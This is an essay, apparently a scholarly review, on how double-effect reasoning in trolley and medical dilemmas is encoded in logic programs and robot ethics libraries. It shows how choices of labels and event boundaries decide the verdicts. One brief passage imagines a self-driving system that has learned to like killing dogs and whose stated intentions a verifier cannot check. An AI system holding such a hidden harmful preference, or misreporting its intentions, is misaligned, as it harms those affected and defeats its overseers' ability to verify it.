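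Quinn could reply that the harm must come from the aspect of the involvement that helps the agent. Jack needed Sam out of the library, but the drive killed him. This reply would also excuse Bennett's terror bomber, who needed the civilians to look dead and can call their actual deaths incidental. To excuse Jack but not the bomber, Quinn would have to say how closely the useful involvement and the harm must be connected, which is the closeness problem again.

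Jack's case is perhaps less damaging than it looks. Tricking a man onto a road where you expect him to die, just to have the library to yourself, does seem to treat him as disposable. Bill's case reveals a more definite flaw, and so does the case of a terror bomber who aims at a school but hits a hospital. His plan for the children failed, so the definition counts his agency as indirect, yet he is surely no better than a bomber with good aim. Both cases suggest that the definition should depend on what the agent intended and expected, not on what actually happened.

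In another set of cases, a bomb threatens valuable books in a library. In the first, we ask the unsuspecting Mary to carry the box containing the bomb away from the books, and it kills her. In the second, we ask her to put the books in a steel case, expecting the case to protect the books but the bomb to kill her. She forgets her instructions and carries the bomb away instead. In the third, we carry the bomb to the far end of the library, where Mary is working, and leave it beside her. By Quinn's definition, the first case is direct and the other two are indirect. Fischer and colleagues think all three are equally hard to justify.

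Judging the plan by what we intended would account for the second case but not the third, since leaving the bomb beside Mary serves no purpose that involves her. Fischer and colleagues grant that defenders of double effect other than Quinn may say that leaving it there is wrong for some other reason, as Foot said about the hospital gas. But Quinn held that direct agency is harder to justify when everything else is equal, and the first and third cases look equal in every other respect.

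They also use Mary against Quinn's rationale. She doesn't consent to the risk in any of the three cases, and we show her no respect in any of them. If using people is wrong because they haven't consented, then the tactical bomber's victims have the same complaint, since they didn't consent either. Reibetanz (1998) raises the related objection that people can perform some apparently permissible actions for the same reasons that Quinn finds objectionable, so his rationale would condemn actions that the doctrine is supposed to allow.

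### When it is permissible to use someone

Quinn's distinction also covers many acts that nobody minds. A court that summons someone for jury duty deliberately involves him in its work and restricts his liberty by doing so. Jeff McMahan discusses this example in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, along with one in which you ask your wealthy uncle to go out in the rain and roll up your car windows, ignoring a one-in-a-million risk of lightning, and lightning kills him.

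Quinn restricted his principle to acts that would violate someone's rights whatever the agent's intention. The principle then no longer condemns the summons and the errand, but McMahan thinks the restriction excludes too much. Suppose you send your uncle out on the same errand because you hope that lightning will kill him and you will inherit his money. Asking him to close the windows violates no right, since otherwise the innocent request would violate it too, so the restricted principle doesn't apply. Yet your hope that he will die seems to make your request much worse than the innocent one.

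The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises a similar difficulty about a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades. Shelly Kagan pointed out that if someone else shoved him onto it, we would say the shover intended the harm to him as a means. The entry concludes that we should say the same of the soldier who jumps. If so, heroic self-sacrifice is a permissible case of direct agency, although defenders of the doctrine usually explain why it is permissible by calling the death a side effect.

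Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, keeps the usual explanation. On her narrow account of intention, the soldier who jumps intends to muffle the blast and absorb the shrapnel with his body, but not to die. But the shover could say the same about the other man's body. On the narrow account, then, neither death is intended, while on Quinn's account both cases involve direct agency. The obvious difference is that the soldier who jumps has agreed to the use of his body.

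Consent also explains why ordinary surgery is permissible. A surgeon who amputates a leg deliberately does something harmful to the patient, but for a purpose that the patient shares. Self-defence needs a different explanation, because an attacker does not agree to be burned with a flame-thrower.

McMahan's revision of Quinn's principle deals with most of these cases. He calls an act potentially harmful direct agency if the agent intends it to involve or affect a person in the agent's plans, and strictly intends at least one of the following:

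1. An effect on the person that is itself bad for him.
2. An effect that the agent believes is bad for him under some other description.
3. An effect that the agent believes will be enough, in the circumstances, to cause him significant harm or a high probability of it.

There is a stronger presumption against such acts, but facts that McMahan calls "nullifiers" can cancel it. They include the victim's consent, his guilt, and his moral duty to do what the agent intends for him. The bomber who hits the wrong building now counts as a direct agent, because the definition depends on intended effects. The nephew who hopes for lightning also counts, but the nephew who ignores a negligible risk does not. Jury service is direct agency, but the juror's duty nullifies the objection. The attacker's guilt does the same in self-defence, although McMahan admits that killing a morally innocent attacker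 remains puzzling.

On this version, the pusher intends to put the man in the trolley's path and believes this will gravely injure him. The man is innocent and has not consented, so the presumption stands. The bystander at the switch intends no effect on anyone on the side track.

McMahan's third clause relies on expected harm, which failed as a test of intention because it also ruled out the bystander's action. It works better here because he applies it only to effects that the agent intends a person to undergo. This looks like the most successful revision of the doctrine so far, but it depends on a list of nullifiers that someone has to choose.

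### Mikhail's act trees

The legal scholar John Mikhail reaches a similar solution through psychology and law. Demont explains in *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions* that Mikhail models moral intuitions on Noam Chomsky's account of language, in which a formal grammar describes unconscious mental processes. In *Universal Moral Grammar* (2007) and *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011), Mikhail proposed that people who hear about a dilemma unconsciously convert it into an act tree, a diagram adapted from Goldman's theory of action.

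To build the tree, the mind puts the events in order of time and cause, marks the good and bad effects, and works out what the agent is aiming at. It also fills in things that the story leaves out, such as the fact that the man on the footbridge has not agreed to be thrown off it. The main line of the tree runs from the agent's bodily movement through the means to the end, and side effects branch off from it. In simplified form, the two trolley trees are:

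- Footbridge: throwing the man → the trolley hits him → the five are safe. The man's death branches off from the collision.
- Switch: throwing the switch → the trolley changes track → the five are safe. The collision with the man branches off from the change of track, and leads to his death.

The death is a side effect in both trees, so they would get the same verdict if killing were the only wrong that mattered. Mikhail adds battery, the legal wrong of making harmful or offensive contact with someone without consent or another justification. In the footbridge tree, throwing the man and hitting him with the trolley are both batteries, and both lie on the main line. The pusher therefore uses a bad means, even though the death is not itself a means.

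Mikhail (2013), in *Any Animal Whatever*, divides harmful battery into three basic elements: a voluntary bodily movement, an intention to bring about harmful or offensive contact, and resulting harmful contact. The agent need not intend harm, so someone who intends only offensive contact but causes harmful contact still commits harmful battery. This suits the footbridge case well, because the pusher can deny that he wanted to injure the man but can't deny that he wanted to move him and have the trolley hit him.

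Battery does not require direct contact. Pulling away a chair as an elderly woman sits down can be battery, because it makes her hit the floor. American tort law counts contact as intended if the agent is substantially certain that it will happen. By that standard, the bystander who turns the trolley commits battery against the man on the side track. Mikhail therefore separates battery committed on purpose from battery the agent merely knows will result, and concludes that the difference between the two trolley cases is whether the battery is a means or a side effect.

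Two of Mikhail's other cases show that the order of events does not settle this. In each, an agent diverts a train onto a loop of track that leads back towards five people. In one version, hitting a man on the loop slows the train. In the other, a heavy object slows it, but a man is standing in front of the object. The train hits the man before it slows down in both versions, but the agent relies on hitting him only in the first.

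### Choosing which wrongs to list

Counting battery as a wrong improves on looking for intended deaths, because we can imagine the man surviving the collision but not his body stopping the trolley without the trolley touching it. In the split encoding, the blocking of the trolley would get its own negative value, as on Wedgwood's account. The means clause would then forbid the push without a rule joining the blocking to the death.

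It is hard to decide how much the contact should count. Suppose the bystander can reach the switch only by shoving a stranger aside. The shove is also an unconsented contact on the main line, but sparing the stranger a bruised shoulder hardly justifies letting five people die. A means clause that rejects every battery would be as unreasonable as the one that stopped the smart home from turning on its lights. If we allow minor batteries, we have to explain why shoving a man onto the track is so much worse than shoving him aside, and the explanation is surely the harm the trolley will do to him.

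We could count only harmful contacts, but then Cavanaugh's difficulty with the crushed skull would also apply to the collision. McMahan's third clause reasonably answers this by requiring that the agent intend the contact and believe that it will cause grave harm. Much like the rule Foot asked for, his rule connects a harm to an intended means, but it does not treat the harm itself as intended.

The verdict also depends on which other wrongs are on the list. If we add "sending a deadly vehicle towards a person", the bystander's means seems bad too, since she does this when she turns the trolley. To avoid this result, we would have to say that she relies on the trolley's new direction but not on the person in its way, which is Quinn's distinction. Battery also leaves out some cases that Quinn wanted to cover. Lewis's bomber does not need to touch the civilians, and the doctors who study untreated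 patients harm them by omission, whereas Mikhail's definition of battery requires an act.

The pusher might also redescribe the victim, saying that he needs something heavy on the track and that his plan doesn't depend on its being a person. The killer in Pruss's zookeeper case offers a similar defence when he truthfully says that he intended only to shoot a mammal. Quinn and Mikhail can reply that the pusher knowingly uses a person, however he describes the victim. That seems right, but it means that the relevant description of the means is no longer just the one that makes them useful to the agent.

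Simon Fitzpatrick adapts a harder case from an experiment, in which someone is trapped inside a car on a side track. If the car alone would stop the trolley, the agent uses the car but not the passenger. If the passenger's weight is also needed, the agent uses both. An encoding that treats "the occupied car stops the trolley" as a single event would not distinguish these cases.

Fitzpatrick notes that Mikhail stipulates which effects the agents in his cases intend, without giving general principles for deciding. An act tree therefore depends on the modeller's choices, as any other encoding does. If a modeller draws the footbridge tree as Mikhail does but lists only killing as a wrong, the means clause allows the push.

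## Intentions and act values that the modeller writes in

A double-effect program can take an agent's intentions and the moral value of an act as inputs, just as it takes the positions of the trolley and the people. The modeller has then answered part of Foot's question before the program runs. The clearest example is *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* (Pereira and Saptawijaya, 2007), which presents programs for six trolley cases from Mikhail's research.

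### A label for intentional killing

Pereira and Saptawijaya used ACORDA, a logic-programming system that treats each available decision as a hypothesis and computes what would follow from it. The system discards any scenario that breaks a fixed constraint and ranks the rest by a stated preference. On the footbridge, the agent can watch or can shove a heavy object standing nearby. If the object is a person, this rule gives the outcome:

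`end(save_men,i_kill(N)) <- human(X), stop_train(X), kill(N).`

Whatever stands before the arrow holds if everything after it holds. X is the object, N is the number of people killed, and `i_kill` marks an intentional killing. If the object is a heavy man called John, the program reasons as follows:

1. Shoving John puts him on the track.
2. John is heavy, so he stops the trolley.
3. John is human and on the track, so one person dies.
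4. By the rule above, the five survive through one intentional killing.
5. A constraint rules out every scenario with an intentional killing, so only watching remains.

In the switch case, the outcome rule contains `ni_kill`, which stands for an unintentional killing, so the constraint does not apply. The program recommends throwing the switch because one death is better than five.

Steps 2 and 3 form a split encoding, so a means clause would not rule out the shove, and the program rejects it only because of the label in step 4. If a modeller changed `i_kill` to `ni_kill` in that rule, without changing any fact about John or the trolley, the program would recommend the shove. In a variant where a rock stands next to John, the original program recommends shoving the rock. With the changed label, it would accept shoving either John or the rock, because its preference step compares acting with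 watching but not one way of acting with another.

In *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015) object that the modellers have "told" the program whether the outcome fits the moral rule. Nothing in the three conditions (a human, a stopped train, a death) shows that the killing is intentional, so the same conditions could equally lead to `ni_kill`. They also complain that this approach requires a new program for each case, and that the modellers state the link between an action and its consequences when the program should infer it.

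The first complaint is correct, but the one about new programs needs qualifying. Pereira and Saptawijaya (2009), in a longer paper also called *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, printed the code for all six cases, and five of them use the same pair of rules. Under these rules, a killing is intentional if a human stops or slows the trolley, and not intentional if an inanimate object does. This is a small theory of intentional killing, and it can distinguish between similar cases. The program forbids using a switch to drop a man from a footbridge into the trolley's path, but allows using one to collapse the footbridge with a man on it so that the bridge stops the trolley. This matches most people's judgments.

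In effect, the rule forbids using a person as an obstacle, which is closer to Quinn's principle than to a ban on intended deaths. If a modeller changed the footbridge case so that the man stopped the trolley and walked away, with `kill(0)` in place of `kill(1)`, the rule would still produce `i_kill`, and the program would reject the shove as an intentional killing even though nobody died.

Pereira and Saptawijaya also changed a verdict by changing the labels. Their original program forbids the diversion in Mikhail's loop case, where hitting a man slows the train. Most people in the surveys they relied on agreed, but they cite Michael Otsuka's report that most moral philosophers find the diversion permissible. Frances Kamm defends it with a doctrine of triple effect, which separates acting *because* a harm will occur from acting *in order that* it occur. To model her view, Pereira and Saptawijaya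 gave one label to hitting a man who already stands on the loop and another to hitting a man the agent has shoved there. They made the constraint forbid only the second, so the program allows the diversion. They have a reason for the new labels, since shoving the man takes an extra action, but the constraint depends only on the label.

### Where later systems get the intention

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord come closest to inferring an intention. In their version of the dilemma, two people, P1 and P2, are on the track, and the agent can push a third, P3. They include an obligation to keep P1 and P2 alive among the background axioms. The agent knows its situation and believes it has this obligation, and a rule of inference derives the intention that P1 and P2 survive from these premises. They would prefer the agent to derive the obligation from more basic premises, but point out that experimenters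 also explicitly ask human subjects to save the people.

The inference is genuine, but its content comes entirely from the obligation, which does not mention P3. An action passes the clause against bad intentions unless the axioms prove that the agent intends a bad effect. No axiom leads from saving P1 and P2 to intending P3's death, so the push passes.

HERA, a software library for robots, does without the inference. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, have the modeller list what the agent intends by each action. The list has to be consistent and include the action itself, and the action must causally influence every consequence on it. They give three examples:

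- Switch: the agent intends to throw the switch and to prevent the five deaths.
- Overloaded boat: the crew intend to throw the biggest person into the sea and to save the other three. The list does not include his death.
- Care robot: the robot falsely tells the elderly Mr Smith that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. He believes this, exercises and becomes healthy. The robot intends to tell the lie and to make him healthy.

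Mr Smith's false belief has a value of −1 and the robot's plan can't work without it, yet it is not on the list of intentions. It should be by Foot's definition of intention, which includes means. HERA still forbids the lie because it checks separately for bad means. Its designers could require the list to include every link between the action and the goal, but the intention clause would then largely repeat the means clause. The requirement would not solve the footbridge case either, because in a split encoding it would add the man's fall and his blocking of the trolley to the list, but not his death.

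Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, get the intention from the goal that any planning program already has. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that makes this goal true. Their double-effect test requires at least one fact in the goal to have a positive value and none to have a negative value. In the footbridge case, the goal is the single fact that the five men are alive, which is worth +5. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel state that the push meets both requirements.

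The pusher therefore passes the intention clause in both systems whose designers encoded the footbridge, and would pass in HERA if a modeller wrote the list the same way as for the boat. It is hard to call this a programming mistake, because the pusher wants only to save the five and the systems record that accurately. So the means clause has to distinguish the push from the switch. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, whose two scenarios differ only in that clause, test it by removing the victim from the model, whereas the planner removes the harm from the plan.

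A separate intention clause is still useful for catching harm that an agent wants for its own sake. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving systems that each have to hit either a human or a dog. One of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Both hit the dog, but only the system without that intention complies with the doctrine. A verifier needs access to the systems' intentions to tell them apart, so Govindarajulu and Bringsjord think it is impossible to verify a complete black box. A verifier that asked the system what it intends would have to trust its answer.

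They also deny that a verifier can always work out intentions from the values an agent assigns to outcomes. Most people would value winning a million dollars very highly but don't intend to win it, because they know they have little chance. (Other researchers define intention by preferences in a different way, asking whether the agent would still have acted without the effect.)

Berreby and colleagues merge the two clauses by treating using an event as a means as equivalent to intending it. Merging them avoids the odd result that someone can use a harm without intending it. One of the merged rules forbids an action that causes an undesirable event which then causes a desirable one. But the rules can't detect a harm that the agent wants for its own sake. A bystander who turns the trolley because she hates the man on the side track gets the same verdict as one who is horrified by his death.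 Berreby and colleagues acknowledge that the two clauses would no longer be equivalent if a modeller represented intentions explicitly, and they leave better ways of expressing intention to future work.

### The value of a push

For the act clause, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord assume someone has already ranked actions as forbidden, neutral or obligatory. The push passes because nothing in the axioms forbids it. HERA and the planner instead take a number for each action and reject any action with a negative number.

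In the planner's footbridge encoding, the push has a value of −1 because Lindner and colleagues assume that pushing is inherently bad, while pulling the lever in the switch case has a value of 0. They do not require an act's value to agree with the values of its effects, reasoning that deontological theories judge acts in themselves. A modeller who wants the two to agree has to set the values to match.

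Berreby and colleagues treat the push as neutral, arguing that although pushing someone off a bridge is wrong, "the act of pushing alone is not", unlike stealing or lying. Their program computes this value, which improves on having the modeller type in a number. An event is undesirable if it ends a state of affairs to which someone has a right. The crash is undesirable because it ends a life, while the push is neutral because it only moves a man from the bridge to the track.

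The result still depends on which rights and effects the modeller lists. Berreby and colleagues mention safety as an example of a right. If a modeller added safety and recorded that the push ends the man's safety, the push would fail the act clause. But turning the trolley ends the safety of the man on the side track, so a modeller who recorded that too would have to forbid turning it.

All three published footbridge encodings forbid the push because it fails the means clause in each. The planner's encoding also classes the push as a bad act. In a split encoding that satisfies the means clause, the planner would forbid the push if its value were −1 and allow it if its value were 0.

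Any negative number, however small, has this effect because the planner does not weigh an act's value against the benefits. If a modeller gave −0.01 to shoving a stranger aside on the way to the switch, the planner would reject the shove even though the five would die. It is also unclear what the −1 for the push measures. If it reflects the man's death, then the encoding counts the death twice, and pulling the lever should have a negative value too. If it reflects shoving him into danger without his consent, the modeller has adopted something like Mikhail's view of battery and entered its conclusion as a single number.

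In the care-robot example, Lindner and colleagues show that a modeller can move the same wrong from the consequences to the act. If the lie is neutral and the false belief has a value of −1, HERA forbids the lie under the means clause. If the lie itself has the value of −1 instead, HERA still forbids it, but under the act clause. IMMANUEL, a robot running HERA, explains its verdicts aloud. It can tell someone not to lie because lying would use a bad means, but whether it gives that reason depends on where the modeller put the −1.

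### What the name of an act includes

The name chosen for an act can matter even in a system that assigns no values to acts. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) presents FULL, a logic based on Kant's rule that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. FULL evaluates maxims, each of which pairs an action with a purpose. Olson aims to judge maxims without building in moral intuitions such as "do not harm".

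In one example, Karli plans to murder Jan, a rival candidate, in order to get a job and keep it securely. FULL tests the maxim in three steps:

1. It replaces the particular people and the job with variables, which gives a universal law: anyone who wants a secure job over another candidate murders that candidate.
2. It supposes that Karli wills both this law and her own maxim.
3. It looks for a contradiction.

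Someone else wants to get the job instead of Karli, so under the universal law that person murders her. One background fact is that murdering a rival secures a job only if nobody murders you. Karli is therefore willing a world in which murder both is and is not an effective way to get what she wants. This contradiction makes the maxim impermissible.

Olson has achieved part of the aim, since the proof never assumes that murder is wrong. But step 1 turns Karli and Jan into variables and leaves "murder" as it is. That name determines what everyone does in the imagined world and which background facts apply, since the fact about job security concerns actions called murder. Olson admits that FULL might permit the maxim if it described the murder as "karli destroys a collection of cells", which is also true. The facts about murder would then no longer apply to the action, and FULL permits any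 maxim that leads to no contradiction.

Olson also contrasts Karli the murderer, who cuts Jan with a knife, with Karli the surgeon, who cuts Jan to save her life. The harmful action is supposed to be the same in both cases, so that only the purpose explains the different verdicts. But the surgeon's action is described as "cutting a willing patient", which includes the patient's consent, one of the facts McMahan had to list as a nullifier.

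FULL would be a poor basis for an intention clause. Under one of its rules, an agent who wills something also wills whatever follows from it, including what it causes. So a bystander who wills to turn the trolley also wills the death of the man on the side track, just as she would intend it on Sidgwick's definition.

The name of an act matters in the same way in double-effect programs. If the modeller calls the act on the footbridge "push", the man's death is one of its effects and can be tested under the means clause. Calling it "kill" makes the death part of the act, which can then be ruled out under the act clause without considering means. A modeller who uses "kill" for the footbridge also needs a reason not to use it for the switch.

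"Murder" normally means a deliberate and wrongful killing, so calling an act murder implies both that the killing was intended and that it was impermissible. "Lie" also implies an intention, since liars ordinarily want people to believe them. In HERA's model of the care robot, the act's name therefore implies that the robot deceives Mr Smith on purpose, but his false belief is not on the list of things the robot intends.

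Olson cites the Kant scholars Barbara Herman and Onora O'Neill for the view that choosing the right description of an act probably requires moral judgment. If they are right, whoever decides to call what Karli does to Jan "murder" must use some moral intuition before FULL's first step.

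## Tests that ask which event did the saving

If nobody labels the killing as intentional or the push as bad, a program has to determine from the events whether a harm served as a means. The 2015 program by Berreby and colleagues does this by finding the event that saved the five and checking whether that event also harmed someone.

### How the program describes the world

The program is written in answer-set programming, in which the programmer states rules and a solver finds the sets of conclusions that fit them. Its account of the physical world uses a simplified version of the event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986 for reasoning about how events change facts. Time passes in whole steps, and the model has three kinds of item:

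- Fluents, such as "the trolley is on section 2 of the main track" or "the man from the bridge is alive". Most fluents stay true until an event ends them, but the trolley's position lasts for only one step unless an event renews it.
- Actions, which happen at time 0 if the agent chooses them and their preconditions hold. The two actions are pushing and switching.
- Automatic events, which happen without anyone's choice once their preconditions hold. A trolley on one section runs on to the next. If there is a person on its section, it crashes into them instead, because crashing takes priority over running on.

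A single model covers both dilemmas. Five people are on section 4 of the main track, one is on section 3 of the side track, and one is on a bridge. The agent can push the man on the bridge onto section 2 of the main track, or throw the switch while the trolley is still on section 0. The actions themselves change only where the man and the trolley are. Crashes cause the deaths, and every crash has two effects: the trolley is no longer on that section, and the people it hit are dead.

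The program must then determine what led to what. A fluent is a consequence of the event that made it true, and an event is a consequence of the fluents it required. These links form chains, so a crash can be a consequence of a push several steps earlier. Everything that happens also counts as a consequence of itself.

Berreby and colleagues chose this definition over the but-for test, which counts X as a cause of Y if Y would not have happened without X. In their example, Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw his own rock if she doesn't. The bottle would have shattered even without Suzy's throw, so the but-for test does not count her throw as a cause. The program counts her throw because it actually broke the bottle.

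Consequences are not enough for the trolley cases, because the five are saved by a crash that never happens. The program therefore also needs a definition of prevention. One event prevents another if three conditions hold:

1. The first event ends a fluent that the second needs, either directly or further back in the chain of events that would have led to it.
2. Everything else that the second event needs is in place.
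3. The second event does not happen.

An event counts as undesirable only if it directly ends something on the modeller's list of rights. In the trolley case, the only right on the list is being alive. Berreby and colleagues reason that a collision matters only because of what it does to the people involved, and they want to identify the exact event at which the harm occurs.

### Tracing the push and the switch

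The main rule for detecting a bad means forbids an action if one of its consequences is an undesirable event that prevents another undesirable event. Without its time labels, the rule is:

`Impermissible(A) ← Consequence(A, E1), Prevents(E1, E2), Undesirable(E1), Undesirable(E2)`

A is the action, E1 and E2 are events, and the left side holds if everything on the right does.

The companion rule, which forbids an undesirable event that causes a desirable one, does not apply here because no event in the model brings anyone back to life. The program has two more rules of this kind, but neither can ever apply as written, because each requires that a desirable event has happened and that the action prevents that same event.

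When the agent pushes the man, events unfold as follows:

1. At time 0, the man lands on section 2 and the trolley runs from section 0 to section 1.
2. At time 1, the trolley runs on to section 2.
3. At time 2, the trolley and the man are on the same section, so there is a crash. It removes the trolley from the track and ends the man's life.

The crash into the man is a consequence of the push, because it required him to be on section 2 and the push put him there. It is undesirable because it ends a life. It also prevents the crash into the five, who were standing on section 4, because the trolley could have reached them only by continuing from section 2. That second crash would also have been undesirable, so all the conditions of the rule hold and the program forbids the push.

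When the agent throws the switch, the trolley moves to section 0 of the side track, runs along it for three steps, and hits the man on section 3 at time 4. This crash is also an undesirable consequence of the agent's action. But besides killing the man, it only stops the trolley on the side track, where there is nobody further along. Throwing the switch prevents the crash into the five, and this event is not undesirable because its direct effects only move the trolley. The program therefore allows the agent to throw the switch. If a modeller swaps the numbers of people on the two tracks, the proportionality rule forbids throwing the switch.

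This is a real advance on entering the verdict by hand. The rules don't mention trolleys, the same rules give opposite answers in the two cases, and anyone can inspect the steps. Berreby and colleagues' explanation of the difference is less convincing. They say that the death on the side track plays no part in the rescue because the five "are saved whether or not that one person dies", provided the trolley leaves the main track. But on the footbridge, too, the five are saved whether or not the man dies, provided his body stops the trolley. The program can't take this into account because the same event stops the trolley and kills him.

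### Splitting the crash in two

Berreby and colleagues did not publish a split encoding of the footbridge. The one below is a new derivation, made by applying their 2015 rules by hand rather than by running the program. It replaces the crash with two automatic events:

- Collide happens when the trolley and a person are on the same section. It removes the trolley from that section and makes it true that the person has been struck. Like the crash, it takes priority over running on.
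- Die happens when a person on a section has been struck there. It ends that person's life.

The change applies to everyone in the model, including the five and the man on the side track, so it isn't a special exception for the push. Being alive is still the only right on the list. After a push, the trolley reaches section 2 as before, the collision happens at time 2, and the man dies at time 3. The program's definitions and rules then give these results:

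1. The collision is indifferent. Its direct effects are that the trolley is gone from the section and that the man has been struck, and neither ends a listed right. His death follows from the collision but is not one of its direct effects.
2. The man's dying is undesirable, because its direct effect is to end his life.
3. The collision and the dying are both consequences of the push.
4. The collision prevents the five from dying, since the trolley can no longer reach them. Their deaths would have been undesirable, but the collision is not, so the main rule does not apply to it.
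5. The man's dying prevents nothing. The only fluent it ends is his being alive, and no other event in the model needs him to be alive. The main rule does not apply to this event either.
6. The companion rule does not apply, because there is still no desirable event.

So the push passes the means clause and still passes the act clause. It also passes the proportionality rule once the modeller attaches the number of victims to the dying event instead of the crashing event, because one death does not outweigh five. The program has no other test, such as a separate intention clause, so it allows the push. It still allows the switch, because the death on the side track prevents nothing.

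A modeller could restore the ban by also listing a right not to be struck, as Mikhail's account of battery suggests. But another modeller could split the collision again, into the man's body stopping the trolley and the trolley injuring him.

### Whether the choice of events is free of ethics

Berreby and colleagues wanted to shift moral reasoning from the programmer to the program. They planned to build an "ethics-free" model of the world and put a separate layer of ethical rules on top. They thought this separation was essential for modelling general principles.

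The separation works in one respect. Every statement in the lower layer describes non-moral facts, such as where the trolley is, who is alive and what a crash changes. A utilitarian and a defender of double effect could both accept the crash rule, add different principles on top of it, and disagree about the push for reasons visible in the program.

But the upper layer evaluates events, and the lower layer determines what counts as a single event. In both the bundled and split encodings, the trolley stops on section 2, the man dies and the five live. The 
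time of his death differs by one step, which could stand for a fraction of a second. A modeller who only wanted to predict where the trolley would end up would have no reason to prefer either encoding, yet the choice determines whether the push is forbidden or permitted. The complaint that Pereira and Saptawijaya's conditions fit either of two labels therefore has a counterpart here, since the same physical story fits either of two sets of events.

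The published encoding can be defended because a crash is an ordinary event with an ordinary name, and the program describes it the same way wherever it happens. Nobody designed the encoding so that the push would be judged wrong. Consistency guards against describing one case in more detail than another to get the desired answers, but it does not favour the bundled encoding over the split one, which is also applied the same way in every case.

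There may even be practical reasons to model blocking the trolley and dying as separate events. If there is a rock on the bridge as well as a man, the modeller needs an event in which something stops the trolley without dying. An obvious solution is to use one collision event for all heavy objects and a separate death event for people. The modeller also needs this separation for a story in which the man survives his injuries. Berreby and colleagues hoped to generate new dilemmas automatically from their model, and the more variations a model has to cover, the less reason there is to combine the two events.

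The verdict on the switch also depends on the choice of events. If a modeller made the death on the side track a direct effect of throwing the switch, throwing it would be undesirable and would fail the act clause. It would also fail the means clause, because every event counts as its own consequence and this one would both end a life and prevent the crash into the five. To get the usual pair of verdicts, the modeller must therefore put the death and the diversion in separate events in the switch case, but put the death and the blocking in a single event in the other case.

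The diversion happens earlier than the death and in a different place, so there are good reasons to separate the two. William Fitzpatrick's idea of constitution might also justify combining the death with the blocking, if being crushed by a trolley amounts to dying. But the modeller has to settle how the harm relates to the means before writing the lower layer, and the program does not check the answer.

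### A death that the plan does need

The group's later work includes a medical dilemma in which a death really is useful. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, introduced the case, and a French journal article the following year encoded it in more detail: Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, in *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d'évaluation d'actions selon différents principes éthiques* ("Modular declarative framework for evaluating actions under different ethical principles"). A doctor must give the same experimental treatment to 100 patients with a serious disease, and has three to choose from:

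| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Double-effect verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | Forbidden: more harm than good |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | Allowed |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | Forbidden: uses deaths as a means |

Gamma saves the most lives overall, but 30 of its cures depend on transplants from the patients it kills. In the French article's encoding, a transplant can't happen unless the donor is dead, so an undesirable event, the killing, leads to a desirable one, the cure. Separating the poisoning from the dying would not change this, because the transplant requires the death, not just the poisoning. In this respect the doctor is like Foot's judge and unlike the pusher.

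Even so, a modeller could get Gamma past the means clause by splitting the killing in a contrived way. The French article's encoding has separate fluents for a patient's being dead and being alive, and the killing makes the first true and the second false. Suppose two simultaneous events replaced the killing, one making the patient dead and the other making him no longer alive. Only the second would count as bad, because the list of values mentions only the ending of life, but the transplant would depend only on the first. No bad event would then lead to a good one, even though every fluent would have the same value at every moment as before.

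Nobody would accept this encoding, since being dead and not being alive are the same condition. But the program cannot detect the problem, because it has no rule connecting the two fluents. It would treat this split the same way as the much more reasonable split between a collision and a death.

### What the later versions change

The 2017 framework divides the program into four parts: a model of actions, a model of causes, a theory of which events are good or bad, and a theory of which actions are right. Berreby and colleagues describe the first two as entirely ethics-free. Users can replace one part and keep the others, which makes it easy to compare moral theories on the same case.

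The 2017 means rule is narrower than the 2015 one because it covers only bad events that cause good ones, not prevention. This is enough for the medical dilemma, where the cure is an event, but it would not suit the trolley dilemma, where the benefit is that a crash does not happen. If a modeller transferred the bundled trolley encoding to this version without adding a rescue event, the means rule would not forbid the push. The rule comparing harms and benefits would then forbid both the push and the switch, because it would count the death that each causes but not the five people saved.

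The French article restores prevention and returns to the trolley, with two people on the side track instead of one. It also gives the agent's actions priority over the trolley's movement, so the trolley is no longer on both tracks for one step, as it was in the 2015 switch trace. The crash is still a single event that kills people and removes the trolley, and double effect again forbids the push and allows the switch. Act utilitarianism, which requires the action with the best overall results, requires the push because it kills one person and the switch kills two.

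A simple rule against killing forbids both, because it rejects any action with a consequence that ends a life, no matter how many events come in between. It would give the same verdicts in the split encoding, since the man's death is still a consequence of the push. But the rule is stable because it ignores whether the death is a means or a side effect, the distinction double effect is supposed to draw.

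Berreby and colleagues noticed that how effects are broken down can change the result of another of their principles, which requires the agent to choose the action whose worst single consequence is least bad. In their trolley encoding, the crash into the two people on the side track is one consequence with a weight of two, so it is worse than the crash into the man from the bridge. If the modeller listed the two deaths separately, each would weigh the same as the man's death, and the push and the switch would tie. They also offer a version of the principle that adds up all the harm an action does.

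Adding up the deaths solves that problem because the total is the same however the modeller divides them. It can't solve the problem with the means clause, because that clause depends on whether the same part of the event both stops the trolley and kills.

Another paper from the group, *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018), represents omissions as well as actions, and distinguishes causing an outcome from enabling someone else to choose it. It also compares what happened with alternative scenarios, to test whether an outcome would still have occurred if the agent had chosen differently and whether it was unavoidable anyway. For example, if a car hits someone crossing a motorway on foot, it may matter that the next car would certainly have hit them.

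A question of this kind could help with the footbridge case, namely whether the five would still have lived if the man had survived the collision. But Berreby and colleagues apply their tests only to what agents do or fail to do, because they are interested in responsibility for choices. The man's death is an automatic event, so their program can test what would have happened without the push but not what would have happened without the death.

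Two members of the group, Gauvain Bourgne and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, continued the project with other colleagues. *ACE modular framework for computational ethics* (2021) still separates the course of events from their ethical assessment, and specifies what extra information each moral principle needs about a case. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues then gave this framework a more careful definition of causation in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022).

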